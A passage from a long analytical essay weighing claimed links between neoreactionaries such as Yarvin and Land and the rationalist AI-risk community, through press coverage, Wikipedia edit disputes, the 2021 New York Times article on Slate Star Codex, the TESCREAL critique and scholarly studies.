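The case for Yarvin's influence is strongest for Friedman. In a reading list, Friedman recommended Yarvin's blog, particularly *Against political freedom*, but warned that Yarvin "engages in constant hyperbole, so have your salt-shaker handy". Both men also describe government as a business with customers, which is a fairly specific similarity. But the list had eight other entries, including *The Machinery of Freedom*, by Friedman's father, and *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, in which the economist Albert Hirschman contrasted leaving a failing organisation with staying to complain. According to a commenter on jessicata's review, Land and Yarvin also refer to Hirschman's book, so people who use the language of exit need not have taken it from Yarvin.

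Friedman also drew a different conclusion from the business analogy. Yarvin already knew what kind of government he wanted, whereas Friedman thought people could find a good one only through experiments. Land called a similar plan for experimental government nearly neoreactionary, but complained that it assumed existing states would willingly permit the experiments.

Thiel could easily have come across Yarvin by 2009, since readers of a libertarian economics blog, Econlib (2007), were discussing Yarvin within months of his first post. But their essays resemble each other only loosely. Thiel complained that voters dislike capitalism, while Yarvin complained that democracy makes parties fight over power and money. The libertarian Hans-Hermann Hoppe had published *Democracy: The God That Failed* in 2001, and it was on Friedman's list. The one distinctive echo in Thiel's essay is of David Friedman,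 in the closing hope that a single person might build "the machinery of freedom".

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky can have taken his scheme from Yarvin's blog, which began in 2007. Hanson had set out the underlying idea in a 1999 article, and *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson 2007) dates its first version to September 2000. Yudkowsky's proposal is from 2004. They may have influenced Yarvin, but there is little evidence that they did, since he named Prussia as his model and thought futarchy absurd.

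The AI-risk community's influence on Land is much clearer. He used its terms, responded to its thought experiments and named the people he was arguing with. His dispute with Anissimov dates from 2013, about a decade after Yudkowsky turned to making AI safe.

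## How journalists and Wikipedia described the ties

People who have heard that worry about AI is connected with neoreaction probably got the idea from a handful of press articles or from Wikipedia, rather than from Yarvin's or Yudkowsky's essays. Some of these accounts relied on one another.

### TechCrunch and The Baffler

In November 2013, TechCrunch, a news site about start-ups, published "Geeks for Monarchy" by Klint Finley. RationalWiki, a site that debunks and mocks fringe ideas, credits the article in its entry *Neoreactionary movement* with bringing neoreaction to attention outside the Bay Area and LessWrong. Finley mentioned LessWrong in only one sentence, writing that readers might have seen neoreactionaries there and on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, having "cryptic conversations" about Moldbug and the Cathedral. LessWrong threads from 2012 do contain such conversations.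 Finley did not say that the movement was popular on LessWrong or had started there.

Finley also listed personal connections. Friedman had recommended Yarvin's blog, and the Seasteading Institute had scheduled Yarvin to speak at its 2009 conference, though the appearance was cancelled. A co-founder of Yarvin's company had received a Thiel Fellowship, and Anissimov had been media director of an institute that Thiel backed. Finley wrote that this was "enough to make a conspiracy theorist's head spin", but that he was not suggesting a conspiracy and did not necessarily think Thiel was a neoreactionary. He expected that neoreaction would never catch on "beyond a tiny cult following". In *Ready For Prime Time?*, Pollack passed on a sympathiser's complaint that Finley had taken too narrow a view of the movement.

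Anissimov later gave his own account to TracingWoodgrains, a pseudonymous writer who in 2024 published an investigation of Wikipedia's coverage of LessWrong. He said he began reading Yarvin around 2008 or 2009, while working for the institute, but did not tell his colleagues because he feared that politics would overshadow the institute's goals and cost him his friends. By his account, he spoke openly only after the institute let him go in 2012. Anissimov may want to protect his former colleagues, but his story is consistent with the absence of prominent neoreactionaries from the Summits he helped to organise.

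Finley's article also discussed Balaji Srinivasan, an entrepreneur who had given a speech about building a technology-run society outside the United States. He had said in his defence that he was a registered Democrat and was talking about emigration, not secession. Finley guessed that Srinivasan would find neoreactionary views repulsive.

Srinivasan was privately corresponding with Yarvin about the article, in emails that The New York Times revealed in 2021. He told Yarvin that they could not let this kind of story gain traction. If things got hot, he wrote, it might be interesting to "sic the Dark Enlightenment audience on a single vulnerable hostile reporter". The audience would expose the reporter's private details and send hostile stories to the reporter's advertisers, friends and contacts. Boing Boing reprinted the passage.

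Boing Boing thought this was the most important part of the Times article and that the newspaper had buried it. It also complained that the Times was vague about the context, and read the passage as implying that Thiel took part in the discussion and disagreed with the idea. Nothing in the published passage shows that anyone acted on the suggestion. The email is still much better evidence of a tie than a shared use of the word "exit", since it shows Srinivasan and Yarvin planning a common response to bad press. It doesn't show that Srinivasan wanted a monarchy, and it has nothing to do with the AI-risk community.

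Corey Pein first learned of Moldbug from TechCrunch. In May 2014, he drew a far more alarming conclusion from many of the same facts in The Baffler's *Mouthbreathing Machiavellis Dream of a Silicon Reich*. Pein thought neoreactionaries were courting rich people in technology and did not need a mass following. He feared that libertarians might become "tomorrow's neo-reactionaries". In The Nation's *The Reactionary Prophet of Silicon Valley*, Pein's former editor later called his article one of the earliest exposés of the movement.

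Pein had strong evidence about Yarvin, whom he quoted at length. In a 2012 talk, Yarvin told an audience of Californian technologists that Americans would have to "get over their dictator phobia", and the audience applauded. Pein's case against Thiel was weaker. He quoted a 2012 lecture at Stanford in which Thiel said that a start-up was "basically structured as a monarchy". Pein admitted that Thiel had not said the same of society and had never publicly endorsed neoreaction, but still wrote that Thiel clearly saw corporations as the governments of the future and capitalists like himself as the kings. Many people think a company of twenty needs one person in charge but would strongly oppose running a country that way.

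Pein also reported that Friedman and Yarvin fell out publicly in 2009, the year of the cancelled speech, and that Friedman then called for "a more politically correct dark enlightenment". This wording suggests that Friedman objected partly to Yarvin's manner, so the quarrel is not good evidence that he had rejected all of Yarvin's ideas.

Pein never mentioned LessWrong or the institute. He could make a long and hostile case about neoreaction in Silicon Valley without the AI-risk community.

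### Breitbart's origin story

The strongest claim about LessWrong came from the right-wing site Breitbart, which published a guide to the alt-right by Milo Yiannopoulos and Allum Bokhari on 29 March 2016. They wrote that neoreaction began "quite by accident, growing from debates on LessWrong.com", a passage James_Miller (2017) quoted in *LW mentioned in influential 2016 Milo article on the Alt-Right*. According to the guide, LessWrong had urged its members to think like machines and to stop caring about their social standing or other people's feelings, and a group of heretics had naturally emerged.

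Yarvin could not have got his start on LessWrong, because he began his blog two years before it opened. He commented on its predecessor, Overcoming Bias, but Finley traced his beginnings to the comments on other sites, such as 2blowhards. According to TracingWoodgrains, Yarvin wrote only one post about LessWrong, in which he called it "Less Wrongthink" and its members humourless servants of power.

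LessWrong members had a better explanation for the overlap. Zack_M_Davis wrote that Yudkowsky and Moldbug both attracted "a certain type of contrarian nerd", so a few people read both and linked from one to the other. Another member, Vaniver, noted that few neoreactionaries appeared in the 2014 survey, but also knew some who had found each other on LessWrong and then started their own blogs. So the site helped some of them organise, though it did not create the movement.

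Yiannopoulos and Bokhari meant the story of the alt-right's origin among AI researchers as a compliment. It made the movement sound cleverer, and their guide called the neoreactionaries "fearsomely intelligent". Viliam, a LessWrong member, thought a fringe movement would naturally want to associate itself with rationality, and that its enemies would gladly agree because it suited them to treat all their opponents as one group. By March 2017 people had shared the guide more than 32,000 times on Facebook. Common Dreams (2016) summarized it mockingly for left-wing readers. Viliam predicted that Wikipedia would end up using the guide as a reliable source.

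### One sentence on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's editors are supposed to summarise published sources without adding their own research, and to give most weight to sources that Wikipedia classes as reliable. For years its article on LessWrong said only that articles about online monarchists and neoreactionaries had mentioned the site, and Finley's sentence could not support much more than that.

TracingWoodgrains blamed the later changes mainly on David Gerard, a Wikipedia administrator since 2004 who also edited RationalWiki. TracingWoodgrains had taken part in discussions around Alexander's blog and acknowledged being "not a disinterested observer". But most of the evidence in the investigation is public edits and comments, which anyone can check.

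Gerard joined LessWrong in 2010, wrote more than 3,000 comments and said he liked the site, though its conversations about race and IQ repelled him. When someone raised the subject at a meetup, he decided never to go to another. By early 2014 he found much of LessWrong "utterly offputting and repellent". That year he began adding references to LessWrong in RationalWiki's article on neoreaction, including a mention of Anissimov's former job.

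In 2016 Gerard stopped another editor from removing the reference to neoreaction from the Wikipedia article on LessWrong. He argued that neoreaction was one of two things the site was famous for in the wider world. When someone objected that the movement was unpopular on the site, he added the survey result showing that under 2 per cent of members identified with it.

Gerard then cited an essay by Adam Riggio that discussed *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, a book by his friend Elizabeth Sandifer. Gerard had spent six months helping to research, edit and publicize the book, and Sandifer thanked him in it for pointing her to sources. Over the next few years he questioned the survey's reliability, gave neoreaction its own section and deleted the survey result. He also cited the Breitbart guide and an article in the German newspaper FAZ that made the same connection.

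The chain from Gerard to Sandifer to Riggio and back to Gerard's edit is well documented. A reader of the footnote would have taken Riggio for an independent source, but he was partly relaying Gerard's own research. TracingWoodgrains also suspected that Breitbart and FAZ got the story from RationalWiki or Wikipedia, but this is a guess. Yiannopoulos could not remember the context, and FAZ's editors no longer had the notes for their article.

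In 2019 an editor, PDVk, deleted the section, complaining that all its sources derived from earlier versions of the Wikipedia article or from RationalWiki. The complaint was too broad, since Finley wrote in 2013, before Gerard had begun editing either site on the subject. Gerard asked for proof and appealed to Wikipedia's noticeboard for fringe theories, and the section stayed in the article.

Gerard declined to be interviewed for the investigation, saying he did not think it would be a productive use of his time, so his defence here comes from what he wrote on the sites. He argued that he was following the published sources, and that sources which led back to him merely showed that he was an expert. When critics accused him of bias, he rejected the idea that opposing a fringe movement was the same as promoting one. He has a point, since few people would bar a doctor from editing an article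 about a quack remedy. But Gerard cited a review of a book he had helped to research, and he should probably have left that edit to someone else.

Gerard had once been sceptical of the same rules. In 2011 he wrote on LessWrong that anyone who had ever been quoted in a newspaper would laugh at Wikipedia for treating newspapers as reliable.

Neoreactionaries did use LessWrong, as the site's own threads and surveys show. One reader of the investigation on the EA Forum thought it understated the link, and pointed to the then-recent Manifest conference and an afterparty involving Yarvin as signs that the two groups still mixed. But the Wikipedia article gave the movement too much weight. It had a section on neoreaction but no longer included the figure showing how small the movement's following was.

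### The quarrel over Alexander's name

In June 2020 Cade Metz, a technology reporter at The New York Times, was preparing an article about Slate Star Codex. According to Alexander, Metz said he was interested because the blog had warned about the coronavirus early and recommended masks before official bodies did. Aaronson, whom Metz also interviewed, remembered hearing the same reason.

Metz had found out Alexander's surname, Siskind, and intended to print it. Alexander, a psychiatrist, objected that his patients should not be able to read his daily thoughts, and said he feared for his safety. He had received death threats, and unhappy readers had telephoned his workplace. When the newspaper would not agree to omit his name, he deleted the blog and left up a post explaining why. *The New York Times vs. Slate Star Codex* (Sokka shot first, 2021) quotes him admitting that he hadn't "always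 done great" at hiding his name, though he thought he had done better than having it printed in the Times. By Alexander's count, 513,000 people read the post. More than 7,000 signed a petition on his behalf.

Metz explained the decision to publish Alexander's full name in a March 2024 conversation with ZMD, a blogger from the rationalist community, who published it as *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*. Metz said Alexander was worth writing about because he was influential, and that a newspaper should withhold facts about such a person only for a very good reason, such as real danger. He considered the ethics of psychiatry to be Alexander's problem, and added that he had found the name in less than five minutes.

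One reader of the interview noticed that patients already knew the name Siskind and would be searching from it to the blog. A determined reader could discover the surname from the blog, but a Times article would come up whenever a patient looked up the doctor. Metz showed that the name was not much of a secret, but he didn't answer Alexander's main objection. Reason's *The New York Times's Inconsistent Standards Drove Slate Star Codex To Self-Cancel* added that the newspaper did not apply its rule on names consistently.

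The New Yorker published its article in July, before the Times did. Lewis-Kraus (2020), *Slate Star Codex and Silicon Valley’s War Against the Media*, presented Alexander as a "mascot and martyr" in a struggle against the Times, but did not print his surname. The economist and regular commenter David Friedman, in *New Yorker Article on the Slate Star Codex Controversy*, called it perceptive and reasonably fair, and noted that it mostly criticised some people in Silicon Valley for overreacting. Many rationalists disagreed with parts of it without getting angry, which is some evidence that they could tolerate criticism. Metz told ZMD that The New Yorker had been unfair to his point of view.

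Alexander left his job, moved to a new blog and began writing under his real name early in 2021.

### "Silicon Valley's Safe Space"

Metz's article, published on 13 February 2021, described Slate Star Codex as the epicentre of the rationalists and "a window into the Silicon Valley psyche". Metz wrote that the voices on the blog included white supremacists and neo-fascists, and connected the rationalists with Thiel, Yarvin, Land and the founders of DeepMind.

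Matthew Yglesias wrote on his site Slow Boring that the article worked as "a kind of syllogism", starting from Slate Star Codex's popularity with some influential people. In full, the argument would be that powerful people in technology read the blog, the blog exposed its readers to far-right ideas, and those ideas therefore influenced the powerful people.

Metz had good evidence that powerful people read the blog. Paul Graham, who founded the start-up investor Y Combinator, had endorsed it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called it essential reading for "the people inventing the future". Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, also read it.

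Slate Star Codex also had far-right commenters, one of whom explained on the blog how to recruit libertarians to white nationalism. The economist Noah Smith, who defended the rationalists, took the presence of such people for granted and thought Alexander should have banned them. In Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says*, Robby Soave objected that Metz had not begun to prove that the blog had such commenters. Metz did not say how many there were.

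He gave little evidence for the most important step in his argument, that reading Slate Star Codex had influenced the technology industry. On his blog Noahpinion, Smith estimated how much of the industry could have read it. About 8,000 people had answered Alexander's 2020 survey. Even if the readership was four times as large, and every reader worked in technology in the Bay Area, readers would make up 8.3 per cent of the area's 387,000 technology workers. Only about 40 per cent of readers worked with computers, so a more realistic ceiling, using Smith's own figures, is 3.3 per cent. Smith added that 92 per cent of the internet industry's political donations in 2020 had gone to Democrats.

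These figures are good evidence against the idea that the industry as a whole learned right-wing politics from a blog, but they are less useful against a claim about a few very rich men. Newcomer's *Weekend reading*, a newsletter about venture capital, accepted that most people in Silicon Valley disagreed with Srinivasan, but raised the question of where leaders such as Thiel and Marc Andreessen stood on liberal democracy. It described the fight over Alexander as a proxy for that question. If so, Alexander was a poor proxy, because surveys of his readers and his own essays could not show what Andreessen thought.

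Metz wanted to know whether the blog was a gateway to right-wing extremism, and Kelsey Piper, a journalist who belonged to the rationalist community, had advised him to look at Alexander's annual survey, surveys of other groups or traffic to right-wing sites. In the article, Metz wrote that Piper felt it could be unfair to discuss both critics and supporters, and wanted him to prove statistically which side was right. Piper told ZMD the point was that journalists should find out what was true, not just quote one person on each side. Metz said he had checked the passage with Piper before publication. The survey could have ruled out the most dramatic versions of the gateway claim, but settling the question would also have required data on what readers believed before they found the blog.

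Aaronson objected to what the article implied and left out, though he did not think it contained any false statements. It did not mention that the blog might also lead people away from extremism, for instance, although he had told Metz that Alexander had persuaded some readers not to vote for Trump. Metz also wrote that DeepMind's founders, like the rationalists, thought AI could turn against humanity, and so felt they were among the few prepared to build it safely. Aaronson thought this made an ordinary concern for safety sound sinister. Hassabis had been far less worried in 2010, so the comparison simplified the history, but it is not an unreasonable description of a company whose founders wanted both to build AGI and to control who used it.

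Metz mentioned that Alexander had linked to Land's blog. Aaronson replied that this was before Land's neoreactionary turn, when people knew him mainly for his writing on AI and philosophy, and Soave made a similar point. Their chronology is wrong, because Land published *The Dark Enlightenment* in 2012 and Alexander started Slate Star Codex in 2013. A better defence would have been that bloggers link to all kinds of people they disagree with, and that Alexander published his long rebuttal of neoreaction the same year.

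The passage on Charles Murray caused the most anger. Metz wrote that Alexander had "aligned himself" with Murray in one post, and in the next sentence that Alexander had noted in another post Murray's belief in a genetic gap in intelligence between black and white people. Both sentences were accurate, but Alexander had aligned himself with Murray on a guaranteed income, which readers could learn only by following the link. Metz told ZMD that what he wrote was true, that Alexander and his community often discussed race and IQ, and that much of his reporting had not made it into the story. He also found it ironic that people who wanted to be free to explore any subject thought he should have avoided this one.

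The evidence Metz printed did not support the inference he suggested to readers. But a 2014 email from Alexander, which came out that month, showed that the inference was closer to the truth than Alexander's defenders knew. Smith added a note to his article saying that Alexander was less guarded in private about some right-wing beliefs.

Metz had also reported that Alexander described some feminists as something close to Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Alexander replied that he had meant a particular group whom he accused of bullying people until they were suicidal, and that he had since crossed out the line and asked people not to quote it out of context. On women in technology, he said his research suggested "no average gender difference in ability". On his links to the right, he said he had met Thiel once, at a party, and exchanged about two sentences with him.

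He also accused the Times of taking revenge on him for embarrassing it. This is somewhat plausible, since Metz had told people he was interested in the early warnings about the coronavirus, and Aaronson found nothing about them in the article. But after eight months of public argument, any reporter would have had to write a different story.

In *The Framers and the Framed*, published on The Scholar's Stage, the essayist Tanner Greer agreed that Metz's article misrepresented the rationalists but thought it silly to call it a hit job. Greer had sided with Alexander and helped to organise the petition. He argued that reporters have to leave out most of what they learn, and that they choose what to keep according to what they think the story is about. He quoted a former Times editor who recalled reporters scrambling to find stories that matched "the narrative" their editors had already set. In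 his view, Metz and his editors already had a story about technology and the far right, and fitted an odd group of bloggers into it. Greer thought a critic with a different story in mind would have written less about politics and more about what he considered the rationalists' absurd appeals for money to prevent an AI catastrophe.

David Friedman took a position between Greer's and Alexander's. In a comment on Greer's essay, he pointed out that Metz had put the sentence about white supremacists between two quotations from Friedman, so that a careless reader would think Friedman had said it. He thought the article made Alexander look worse than the evidence justified, but because it included some praise, he did not think Metz had tried to make Alexander look as bad as possible.

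After the article appeared, Gerard wrote that he had sent Metz "SO MUCH material" and could see "the ghosts" of it in the text. He was pleased with the article and called it "good enough", though it was not the one he had wanted. So one of Alexander's most determined critics was a source, as Aaronson was on the other side. But Gerard's account doesn't establish which sentences came from him, and Metz also had his own reporting, including Srinivasan's emails.

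### Later retellings

Metz wrote about the rationalists again on 4 August 2025, in "The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion", which covered Lighthaven, their meeting place in Berkeley, and Secular Solstice, their winter festival. This time he compared them to a religion and described their concerns about AI as "near-religious". In audio commentary, he called the case that AI is dangerous an argument based on faith.

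ZMD put the objections to Metz in another interview eight days later. ZMD said that people who worried about AI had written hundreds of thousands of words of argument, and that an uncertain argument is not a leap of faith. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind modern AI, had left Google in 2023 to warn about the danger, and he had not got the idea from rationalist fiction. Metz, who had broken the story of Hinton's departure, replied that many of Hinton's students disagreed with him. He said nobody knew how to get from existing systems to the ones people feared, and that his job was to explain this gap to ordinary readers.

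Metz was right that experts disagreed, but that only justifies calling the forecast disputed. The rationalists do have rituals, a shared vocabulary and a belief that the world may end, so the comparison with religion partly describes how they live, but it isn't evidence about whether the forecast is correct.

Other accounts of neoreaction in technology leave out the rationalists. Talking Points Memo's *Thiel, Silicon Valley and the Rise of Tech Neo-Reaction*, apparently from late 2021, discussed Thiel and Yarvin, then other investors, without mentioning LessWrong or the fear of AI. In May 2026 the Stanford professor Adrian Daub discussed his forthcoming book, *What Tech Calls Governing*, on Straight White American Jesus' *The Sunday Interview*. According to the programme's summary, Daub rejects the claim that the technology world as a whole has changed its politics and blames a small class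 of billionaires, including Andreessen, Thiel and Elon Musk, who moved right in a backlash against the social pressures that followed the pandemic and the accountability demanded by the MeToo movement. If he is right about the timing, blog debates from 2012 had little influence on that shift.

Third Bit (2026), a commentator's site, linked Thiel to TESCREAL, a critics' name for a bundle of movements that includes rationalism and effective altruism. It said TESCREAL's advocates believe that democratic institutions should not constrain people who share their vision, and it gave Thiel as the clearest example of this politics in practice. Thiel is a strange choice, since he had publicly broken with Yudkowsky by then.

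Third Bit also stated that Thiel funded Yarvin's writing through grants from a nonprofit. Finley and Pein, who looked for links between the two men, reported no such grants. The money they and others traced was an investment in Yarvin's software company.

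## How scholars and critical authors described the ties

The label TESCREAL, which one commentator attached to Thiel, comes from an attempt to explain why companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist whom Google dismissed after a dispute over a paper on language models, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, began using it in 2023. They made their full case in "The TESCREAL bundle", published in the journal First Monday in April 2024. The letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Neoreaction is not on the list, and libertarianism comes in mainly through the Extropians.

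Gebru and Torres traced where ideas came from, Elizabeth Sandifer read the texts closely, and Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied how the AI safety community recruits people and produces research. These methods yield different kinds of evidence, not all of it about politics.

### The TESCREAL argument

Torres's argument in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023) starts from the claim that the seven movements belong together. Torres pointed out that each grew out of earlier ones and that the same people appear in several. Yudkowsky, for instance, went from the Extropians to singularitarianism and then founded LessWrong. Torres compared the movements to towns that have sprawled into one another. The movements also share a hope that advanced technology will let humanity's descendants live indefinitely and settle the universe in vast numbers.

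Brennan's essay *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in a magazine close to effective altruism, accepted part of Torres's argument. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it will cause deaths, but both assume that AI will largely decide the future and that minds descended from ours could spread across the stars. Brennan compared them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look similar to a medieval peasant because they also share assumptions. But the essay objected that Torres treats the premises of a debate as a creed that everyone in it holds, when an effective altruist, for example, can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

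James Hughes, who had spent years opposing the libertarian transhumanists, and Eli Sennesh called TESCREAL a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible tenets. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong said he had never met a cosmist.

Torres replies that not every member holds the most radical views, but the most influential ones often do. That leaves a problem, because the Truthdig article defines membership in two ways. It first describes a "TESCREAList" as "someone who endorses most or all of this bundle", and later as "anyone who's linked to more than one of these ideologies". The second definition doesn't require agreement, so someone could meet it by going to a rationalist meetup and giving to an effective altruist charity while rejecting most of the bundle.

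Next comes the claim about eugenics. Globaia, in a digest of the First Monday paper, lists the main evidence. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Members of the Extropians' list discussed race and intelligence, and some worried that the media would brand transhumanists as racists or "neo-eugenics". (That worry shows that they knew how they looked, which is different from showing that the description was right.)

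One objection is that sharing a word with Huxley does not show that Max More's movement descended from his ideas. More started it three decades after Huxley's essay, and its reading list leaned on Rand and David Friedman. Gebru and Torres reply that the aim of improving humanity stayed the same, but individuals and parents are now supposed to choose what the state used to impose. They call this a second wave of eugenics. Whether that is fair depends on what was wrong with the first wave. Free choice removes forced sterilisation, but it may not stop people from ranking others' worth by their supposed intelligence.

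Torres also quotes a passage in which Bostrom listed "dysgenic" pressures among the existential risks, because less intellectually accomplished people might have more children. In the same 2002 paper, Bostrom added that IQ scores had been rising and that natural selection was too slow to matter before other developments made the question moot. He expected one of these to be that parents could choose their children's genes. So the passage is quite good evidence for what Torres calls "liberal eugenics", but weak evidence that Bostrom feared a decline in intelligence.

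Gebru and Torres argue that this outlook drives the race to build AGI. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profits but thinks this is only part of the explanation, and cites Jaan Tallinn's early investment in DeepMind and Musk's part in founding OpenAI. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) instead attributes the outlook of AI executives partly to the "Californian Ideology", a 1996 term for a mixture of free-market politics and faith that technology can bypass slow political institutions. In this account, longtermism can support the race or provide reasons to criticise it. Hassabis went to the Singularity Summit more to find an investor than for its ideas, which fits this account at least as well as Gebru and Torres's.

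The paper's abstract, as reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, traces the framework behind AGI to Anglo-American eugenics and says that "as a result" many of the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes remain. Descent alone can't establish this, since movements often drop their founders' views. Gebru and Torres also have more recent evidence, of a practice that would be objectionable whatever the movement's origins. According to Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, the Centre for Effective Altruism tested a scoring system for people in which an IQ of 100 lost them points and only an IQ above 120 could earn any.

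Torres also considers the bundle dangerous because a glorious enough future could justify almost anything done to reach it. Torres's examples include Yudkowsky's argument that torturing one person for fifty years would be better than putting a speck in the eye of each of an unimaginably large number of people. Brennan replied that moral philosophy is full of repugnant hypotheticals, and that Torres had found little sign of anyone acting on these. Longtermists mostly raised money, advised governments and courted journalists, like other movements.

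Yudkowsky's support for military strikes on data centres, even at the risk of nuclear war, is a harder case, because he meant it as policy. Brennan responded that Torres also wants a moratorium on AI research and has not explained how anyone would enforce it without threatening force.

Another of the paper's conclusions does not depend on this history or on any view of eugenics. Gebru and Torres argue that engineers can test a system built for a particular purpose, but nobody can properly test one meant to do everything. Navaie (2026), writing from within the field in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, similarly concedes that no finite set of tests can give comprehensive assurance about a general-purpose system. Navaie wants stricter standards of evidence, while Gebru and Torres question whether anyone should build such a system.

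### Sandifer's close reading

In *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, a work of literary criticism launched in 2016, Sandifer reads Yudkowsky, Yarvin and Land side by side and looks for places where each man's reasoning leads to conclusions he did not want. The title refers to Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment posted on LessWrong in 2010, in which a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist and failed to help create it. The thought experiment became famous because Yudkowsky deleted the discussion of it.

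Several people, including Yudkowsky, worried that Sandifer's book would link him to neoreaction. She replied in Eruditorum Press' *Neoreaction, Rationalism, and Eliezer Yudkowsky* that "Eliezer Yudkowsky is not a neoreactionary." She wrote that he had explicitly repudiated the philosophy and was hostile to its worst beliefs, and she offered to correct any wording that suggested otherwise. She noted that the book also discusses the anticolonial writer Frantz Fanon, and that nobody would conclude from this that Yarvin was a socialist. She considered Yudkowsky a crackpot but said she had needed someone in the book who wasn't evil. She also acknowledged that the basilisk had frightened few people and that Yudkowsky did not believe in it.

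People who cite the book as proof that rationalism and neoreaction are the same thing claim more than its author did. A close reading can show that two arguments have a similar structure or fail in a similar way, but a shared idea is the weakest kind of tie.

Sandifer did claim that the groups "intersect" heavily, relying on other evidence. This included the familiar examples of Anissimov, Thiel, and Yarvin's comments on Overcoming Bias. She also cited Land's novella *Phyl-Undhu*, in which a character called Alex Scott presents Scott Alexander's theory about why the universe seems empty of other civilisations. The novella is good evidence that Land read Alexander, but it doesn't show whether Alexander welcomed his interest.

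Sandifer also reported, from the accounts of people who had been active on LessWrong, that a "significant chunk" of its community was vocally neoreactionary and a larger part was willing to take such ideas seriously. In the surveys, a few per cent of respondents at most described themselves as neoreactionaries, though a group that small could still write a lot of comments. Her more careful claim, that neoreactionaries were more common on LessWrong than in the rest of the world, is probably right.

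### Ahmed's study of the community

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (First Monday, 2024), Ahmed and her colleagues asked how the AI safety community sustains itself. They call the field an "epistemic community", meaning a group that shares values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. They studied it at four sites: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

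The paper opens with an imagined student. She joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the community's forums, takes a job building language models and spends her evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums. At each step, the community gives her both reasons to care about AI risk and research on what to do about it. The paper concludes that community-building and research reinforce each other, and that members who move into companies, universities and policy organisations take the community's assumptions with them.

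In the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said her team's work began in 2022, when they looked at who received money from the FTX Future Fund, the grant-maker backed by Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur later convicted of fraud. She said the AI safety field was not very big but had a lot of money from philanthropists and technology billionaires. She added that much of its research went straight onto forums without peer review, and that people quickly built on one another's posts.

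The sample started with one fund's grants, and a fund close to effective altruism will mostly support people close to effective altruism. The sample was therefore likely to look more unified than the field as a whole, as Ahmed's own remarks suggest. She said that most of the people she had interviewed were earnest and that not all of them identified as effective altruists or believed in longtermism. She remembered people in the movement's branded clothing telling her that they just liked the community.

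The study names effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety when describing the field's core ideas, and it is not about libertarians or neoreactionaries. The closest thing to a political accusation came on the podcast, where Ahmed recommended the work of Mollie Gleiberman. Gleiberman compares effective altruism's structure to that of the Federalist Society, a network of conservative American lawyers. In Ahmed's summary, the movement is conservative but presents itself as radical. But an organised minority of any political persuasion can place its people in institutions, so a similar structure is weak evidence of similar views.

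How much power this gave the community is also uncertain. Ahmed said in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* that in recent years about a fifth of the people on Time magazine's list of the most influential people in AI came from AI safety. Like Ahmed, Kalish treated the community as an epistemic community, but the thesis *Existential Risk*, which covers the United States and China from 2015 to 2024, found that it had failed to gain lasting influence over policy in either country. Both can be true, since it is much easier to gain prominence in a magazine than to get a law passed.

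### Scholars of neoreaction, and Becker

Academic work on neoreaction has given AI risk very little space. Joshua Tait's chapter on Yarvin in *Key Thinkers of the Radical Right* (2019) treats him as a political writer who came out of libertarianism and turned against democracy. Such a writer's views owe a good deal to free-market economics and Carlyle and almost nothing to fear of superintelligence.

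Harrison Smith and Roger Burrows take a wider view in "Software, Sovereignty and the Post-Neoliberal Politics of Exit" (*Theory, Culture & Society*, 2021). Their main example is Urbit, Yarvin's computing system, which they interpret together with seasteading as an attempt to build ways out of the nation state. They trace the idea to *The Sovereign Individual*, a 1997 book that predicted digital technology would let rich people escape governments. Their argument does not concern the danger of AI.

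Smith and Burrows discuss Yarvin, Land, Thiel and Patri Friedman together as neoreactionary thinkers. The grouping makes sense in a study of exit, which all four wrote about, but it goes too far as a description of their politics. Friedman left the laws of his floating towns open, and Thiel has said that Yarvin's programme would not work. The grouping has the same weakness as the broader definition of a TESCREAList, since both treat people who share one idea as members of the same movement.

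So authors can mostly write about AI safety's origins without discussing neoreaction, and vice versa. Land is the exception, because his politics and his view of AI are hard to separate.

In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, writes about Kurzweil, Yudkowsky, the effective altruists and the billionaires who want to settle space, and criticises what he calls an ideology of technological salvation. On the ties, including Bostrom's message and the rationalists' dealings with neoreactionaries, the book mostly collects material that was already public. Becker's scientific training matters more where he argues that the promised futures will not happen, for example because Mars is a terrible place to live and exponential growth cannot continue for ever. His claims about Mars and AI have to be judged separately, and people's political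 ties would not settle either.

### The lineage in papers of 2025 and 2026

Many researchers now come across these claims in the introduction to a paper about something else. Some recent introductions include a short, fairly neutral history of the field. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), Roytburg and Miller begin with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, move on to a 2016 research agenda called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and say that effective altruism heavily influenced the field's direction. They do not mention eugenics in this history. Their network analysis of more than 6,000 papers found that safety and ethics researchers mostly work with their own side, which is evidence of a division today but does not establish who caused it.

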